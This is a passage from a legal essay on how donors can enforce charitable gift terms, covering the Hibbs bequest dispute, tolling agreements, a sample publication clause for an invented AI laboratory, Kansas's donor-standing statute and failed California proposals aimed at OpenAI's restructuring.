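Hibbs left $5 million to the University of Missouri for six posts in its business school. Each professor had to be a "dedicated and articulate disciple" of the Austrian School, a free-market tradition in economics. The university's lawyers, Layton, Cooper and Carr (2018), in *Brief of Relator, the Curators of the University of Missouri*, quoted the terms meant to enforce this:

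- Every four years, the university had to tell Hillsdale College in Michigan who held each post and certify that the person was a disciple.
- If it failed to do so, there was a legal presumption that the money should go to Hillsdale.
- If a post stayed vacant for five years in a row, Hillsdale received the fund for that post.
- The university could change other terms if that became clearly necessary to carry out his wishes, but not the five-year rule or the free-market requirement.

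Hillsdale sued in 2017, alleging that the university had knowingly appointed people who were not Austrian economists. The parties then fought over which county's court should hear the case, as Foley & Lardner's *Litigating Donor Intent* recounts. The Missouri Supreme Court chose the university's home county in 2019, and the parties settled before any court decided what Hibbs had meant. The Associated Press (2019) reported that they split the endowment, by then worth about $9.2 million, and that Hillsdale gave up its oversight.

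### Promises that an outsider can check

A breach is easier to prove and to date when the promise is measurable and has a due date. It is easier to tell whether a post is empty than whether an economist is a dedicated disciple. The university said it had chosen to "focus on some Austrian tenets" that suited its teaching. The will didn't say what happened if the university filled a post with the wrong economist and certified him anyway, so Hillsdale probably had to argue that such a post counted as vacant.

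Precise conditions can also be hard to meet. The donor in *L.B. Research* required the chair to go to a tenured cardiac surgeon with training in basic research, outside funding, a record of mentoring and no administrative job in the department. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, a university lawyer had worried about this level of detail. The university accepted the gift because it thought it already employed a suitable candidate, but several years later it still could not fill the chair.

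Founders can also make a promise harder to change by putting it in a contract with an outsider, which normally can't be amended without the outsider's consent. If the promise appears only in the articles of incorporation, a later board may be able to amend it, as OpenAI's did with its open-source commitment in 2020.

### Someone to enforce the promise

Naming an enforcer in the gift agreement resolves the question of standing in California, and a donor who reserves the right to sue has standing even under Connecticut's strict rule. An institution named as enforcer can outlive the donor, but it may not want the role. Larry Arnn, Hillsdale's president, tried to talk Hibbs out of the plan and told him he would never get the university to comply, according to The Hillsdale Collegian's *Hillsdale settles with Mizzou*.

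A gift that passes to another charity on breach gives the enforcer a reason to act. But courts dislike forfeiture and resolve any ambiguity against it, as Vogel noted in *L.B. Research*. She also quoted an earlier court's statement that someone who receives a purely conditional gift "has no enforceable duties" and can only lose the gift. A donor who wants a judge to order the charity to comply should therefore write the promise as a duty as well as a condition.

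The money can also tempt the enforcer to settle. Hillsdale received about $4.6 million and stopped supervising the rest, which may be the opposite of what Hibbs wanted. Once a charity has spent a gift, as AI laboratories usually do, nothing is left to pass on.

Periodic certification helps people discover a breach. Michael Moritz gave Ohio State University $30.3 million in 2001 for law scholarships. It emerged only years later that the endowment held less than the agreed amount and paid for far fewer scholarships than he had intended, according to Schmidt and Salmon in *The Kansas Government Just Protected Charitable Donations*. A yearly statement of the balance would probably have revealed the problem much sooner.

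Like a PBC's reports to its shareholders, a certificate can also start the limitations period, so whoever receives it has to read it. Hibbs's four-year interval was too long for a state with a three-year deadline, because an open breach just after one certificate could become too old to challenge before the next. The parties may also disagree about whether the certificates arrived. Missouri's business dean sent Hillsdale a letter every four years, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Hillsdale College Sues U. of Missouri for a Dead Donor's Money*, but Arnn said the university had not reported consistently.

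### Pausing the deadline

A tolling agreement pauses the limitations period while it lasts, so a donor with suspicions can keep talking to a charity without losing her claim. In *Don Johnson Productions, Inc. v. Rysher Entertainment*, Presiding Justice Turner (2012) upheld one that had lasted almost seven years. The actor Don Johnson's company said it was owed half the profits from a television series. In May 2002 the producer's lawyer signed a letter pausing the deadline until the producer gave 30 days' notice. The producer never did, and Johnson's company sued in February 2009.

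The letter also paused laches and barred both sides from using the agreement against each other for any other purpose. The second term is a sensible one for a donor to copy, because without it, her request for a pause is good evidence that she already suspected a breach.

Musk could have asked for such an agreement in September 2020, when he complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. If the three years began with the March 2019 announcement, he had about 18 months left, which a pause would have preserved. OpenAI might have refused, but then he would have known not to rely on its reassurances. He would also have needed Microsoft's signature to protect his claim against Microsoft.

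Pausing the deadline when the donor makes the gift is harder. Section 360.5 of the California Code of Civil Procedure limits a written waiver of the deadline to four years beyond the date the time to sue would have expired, though the parties can renew it. Turner held that this limit did not apply to Johnson's agreement, which the parties had made to try to settle an existing dispute. Legislators had wanted to stop lenders from demanding unlimited waivers when they made loans, and a donor who demands one with her gift seems similar to those lenders.

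Delaware gives the parties more freedom to set their own deadline for suing. Under section 8106(c) of the Delaware Code, a written contract involving at least $100,000 can set a period of up to 20 years after the claim accrues. The parties can define that period by reference to a later event, according to the Delaware General Assembly's summary of the law. The section covers claims based on the contract, so a separate claim for breach of trust might still face the usual deadline. The charity's investors would also face the risk of a suit for much longer.

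### A sample clause and five steps

Suppose that in January 2027 a donor gives a $10 million endowment to Larch Laboratory, an invented charity, on these terms:

> Larch will publish every paper this fund pays for within twelve months of finishing it. Each January it will send the donor and Rowan College a signed list of the papers due in the previous year and the dates it published them. If it sends no list, all those papers count as late. Each late paper is a separate breach, and the donor or Rowan may sue over it within three years of the list that first shows it. If Larch is late with more than half the papers due in each of two years in a row, what is left of the fund goes to Rowan.

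Larch then drifts away from open research in five steps.

| Year | What Larch does | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Publishes one paper three months late after a safety review | One breach, probably not worth a lawsuit |
| 2029 | Forms a company to sell its research | No breach, and no deadline starts |
| 2031 | Lets the company use results first, so 6 of the 20 papers due are late | Six breaches, which the donor or Rowan can sue over until January 2035 |
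| 2033 | Calls most results "internal notes" and finishes only four papers, all published on time | No obvious breach |
| 2035 | Stops publishing and misses every deadline that year and the next | Rowan can claim the fund in January 2037 |

The clause prevents the trap that the donor to the Alder Institute faced. If this donor complains in 2029 that Larch is "going commercial", that cannot start the period for papers that Larch withholds in 2031. She also loses nothing important by ignoring the late paper in 2028. Even if a California court treated the sentence about timing as a waiver, the 2035 deadline would fall well within the four extra years.

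The fourth step is the weak point. Larch's list looks perfect even though the laboratory now publishes a fifth as many papers as before. Rowan would notice the drop, but it would have to prove that the internal notes were papers. A promise to publish "all results" would close this gap but cause repeated arguments about trivial results. The clause also covers only research that the fund pays for, so Larch could keep everything else secret from the first day.

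### Statutes that let donors sue

A statute can help donors who never negotiated such terms. Kansas's donor-standing statute, the Donor Intent Protection Act, took effect on July 1, 2023, while a similar effort in Ohio had stalled, according to Faegre Drinker's *Kansas Allows Donor Standing Under UPMIFA* (2023). Iowa and North Carolina also have donor-standing statutes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*, and courts in Kentucky, Louisiana, New York, Oklahoma and Texas have recently let donors sue without such a statute.

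The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2170* lets a donor sue even if she did not reserve the right to. She must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within 40 years of the date of the agreement. After her death, her executor or a living person she named in the agreement can sue. The court can order the charity to comply, restore misspent money or transfer the fund to another charity that the donor chooses. It cannot award her damages or return the gift.

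The period starts when the donor discovers "the violation", and the act doesn't mention what she should have known. If courts read those words literally, early suspicion would not count against her. But the period is two years, shorter than the three that Musk had. The 40-year limit would also bar suits over some very slow drift, and a similar rule would have stopped the Robertsons' suit against Princeton.

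The act would do little for most donors to AI laboratories. It covers only individuals who give under a written agreement to a charity with its main office in Kansas, and only endowments that hold a single donor's money. Musk gave OpenAI money to spend rather than an endowment, and gave much of it through other organizations, so his gifts would not have qualified even if OpenAI's main office had been in Kansas.

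### California's failed proposals

In March 2025 Assemblymember Diane Papan proposed AB 501, a bill to stop OpenAI's original restructuring plan. It would have barred certain large nonprofits from becoming companies or selling assets with a "cumulative" value of more than $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025). If "cumulative" meant adding up separate transfers, a charity could not have avoided the limit by selling its assets in small pieces, as it perhaps can under the Massachusetts notice rule.

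The bill lasted about ten days in that form. On April 3, Papan replaced the entire text with provisions on aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) shows that it became law in September 2026 as a measure on lawsuits, liens and other encumbrances.

Poornima Ramarao filed a much more ambitious ballot proposal in December 2025, with the backing of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Its first version would have let a new state board reverse conversions that had taken place since January 1, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The amended text, Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*, did not give the board that power, but several of its provisions were well suited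 to slow drift:

- A conversion could be a "series of transactions", so a charity could not escape by splitting it up.
- A nonprofit would need a court's approval to give up or dilute any of its control over a company, including by signing a contract that limited its use of that control.
- Each organization would need a certificate every year that it was complying with its mission.
- Any California resident, past donor, or current or former employee could sue.

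The proposal would also have allowed suits by anyone who would benefit if the organization kept its public commitments. Anyone could therefore have sued an organization that had committed to benefiting all of humanity. But the proposal set no deadline for these suits, so defendants would have argued about which existing limitations period applied.

Much of the proposal went beyond charity law. For example, an AI developer would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding what its technology could do. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), expected the measure to cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million, with fees and penalties covering most of the cost. The office was also unsure whether the state and federal constitutions would allow the whole measure.

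The proposal failed on August 14, 2026, because it didn't get the 546,651 signatures it needed (California Secretary of State, 2026). By then OpenAI's restructuring was complete. Only 19 percent of the initiatives ever submitted in California have gathered enough signatures (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the failure doesn't show that voters disliked the proposal.

### Restarting the period with each new act

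A legislature could also provide that every new act carrying out an earlier departure from the mission restarts the time to sue, much as Congress did for unequal pay after *Ledbetter*. Suppose a charity signs a contract in 2027 to license each of its future patents to a company for 15 years. Without such a rule, the signing might be the only breach, even though the charity would license new patents later.

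If each license reopened the whole arrangement, a donor who sued in 2035 could try to undo everything done since 2027, and the company would face that risk for as long as the contract lasted. If using an old patent also counted as a new act, the risk might never end. A charity might also avoid improving a bad arrangement, because any amendment would expose it to a suit.

A narrower rule seems better. Only a new decision or transfer by the charity would restart the period, and the court could change only that act's effects and the charity's future conduct. With a three-year period, the donor could challenge the licenses granted since 2032 and stop future ones, but the company would keep the older patents. California courts might already reach this result under *Aryeh*, but with a statute donors wouldn't have to argue for it. The statute should also set a final deadline, perhaps 20 years from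 the original decision, after which the contract itself could no longer be challenged.

Even this version would hurt investors who had paid for 15 years of patents. They could protect themselves by asking a court to approve the contract before they invested. The request would also alert the attorney general to the arrangement while it was still easy to change.

### Dead donors, rivals and nuisance suits

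These tools all give more power to someone outside the organization, who may use it badly. Doug White, who wrote a book about the Robertsons' dispute with Princeton, told The Chronicle of Higher Education, "You really can’t micromanage the classroom from afar or from the grave". But he doubted that the University of Missouri could rely on academic freedom after accepting Hibbs's terms. The objection is stronger when the terms no longer make sense. For example, a laboratory that promised in 2016 to publish everything might now have to publish a method that helps people build weapons.

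Donors can allow for circumstances they cannot predict. Hibbs wrote that "the human mind cannot predict the circumstances of the future" before giving his trustees limited power to change the terms. In *L.B. Research*, the president of the University of California could choose a new purpose if the whole university system stopped teaching cardiothoracic surgery. Kansas lets a charity ask a court what a restriction means, and still lets courts change an outdated purpose under cy pres. For AI research, the clause could let a reviewer delay a dangerous paper, as long as the delay appeared on the yearly list. The reviewer would need to be independent, because a laboratory that could grant itself the exception would soon use it to delay many of its most valuable papers.

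A more immediate problem is that those who sue to enforce a promise may have their own interests at stake. Musk sued OpenAI while running a competitor, and Hillsdale stood to gain millions if it won. A gift agreement could transfer a donor's right to sue to a neutral enforcer for as long as the donor owns or runs a competing business. That would discourage strategic suits while still letting someone enforce the promise.

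Ramarao's proposal would have made harassing lawsuits more likely. A successful private plaintiff would have received 25 to 50 percent of the penalties plus legal fees, while a successful defendant could have recovered its fees only if the case was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. Requiring 60 days' notice to the state would have stopped few of these suits. Kansas law is much more cautious. A donor who sues there can spend a great deal on lawyers and win nothing for herself, which should discourage most people who don't care about the gift.

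Even reasonable clauses can cause trouble when a charity accepts many of them. If thirty donors each attach a different publication rule, the charity may need consent from all thirty to respond to a new danger. It could offer every donor the same terms and enforcer, but a wealthy donor can still ask for different ones.
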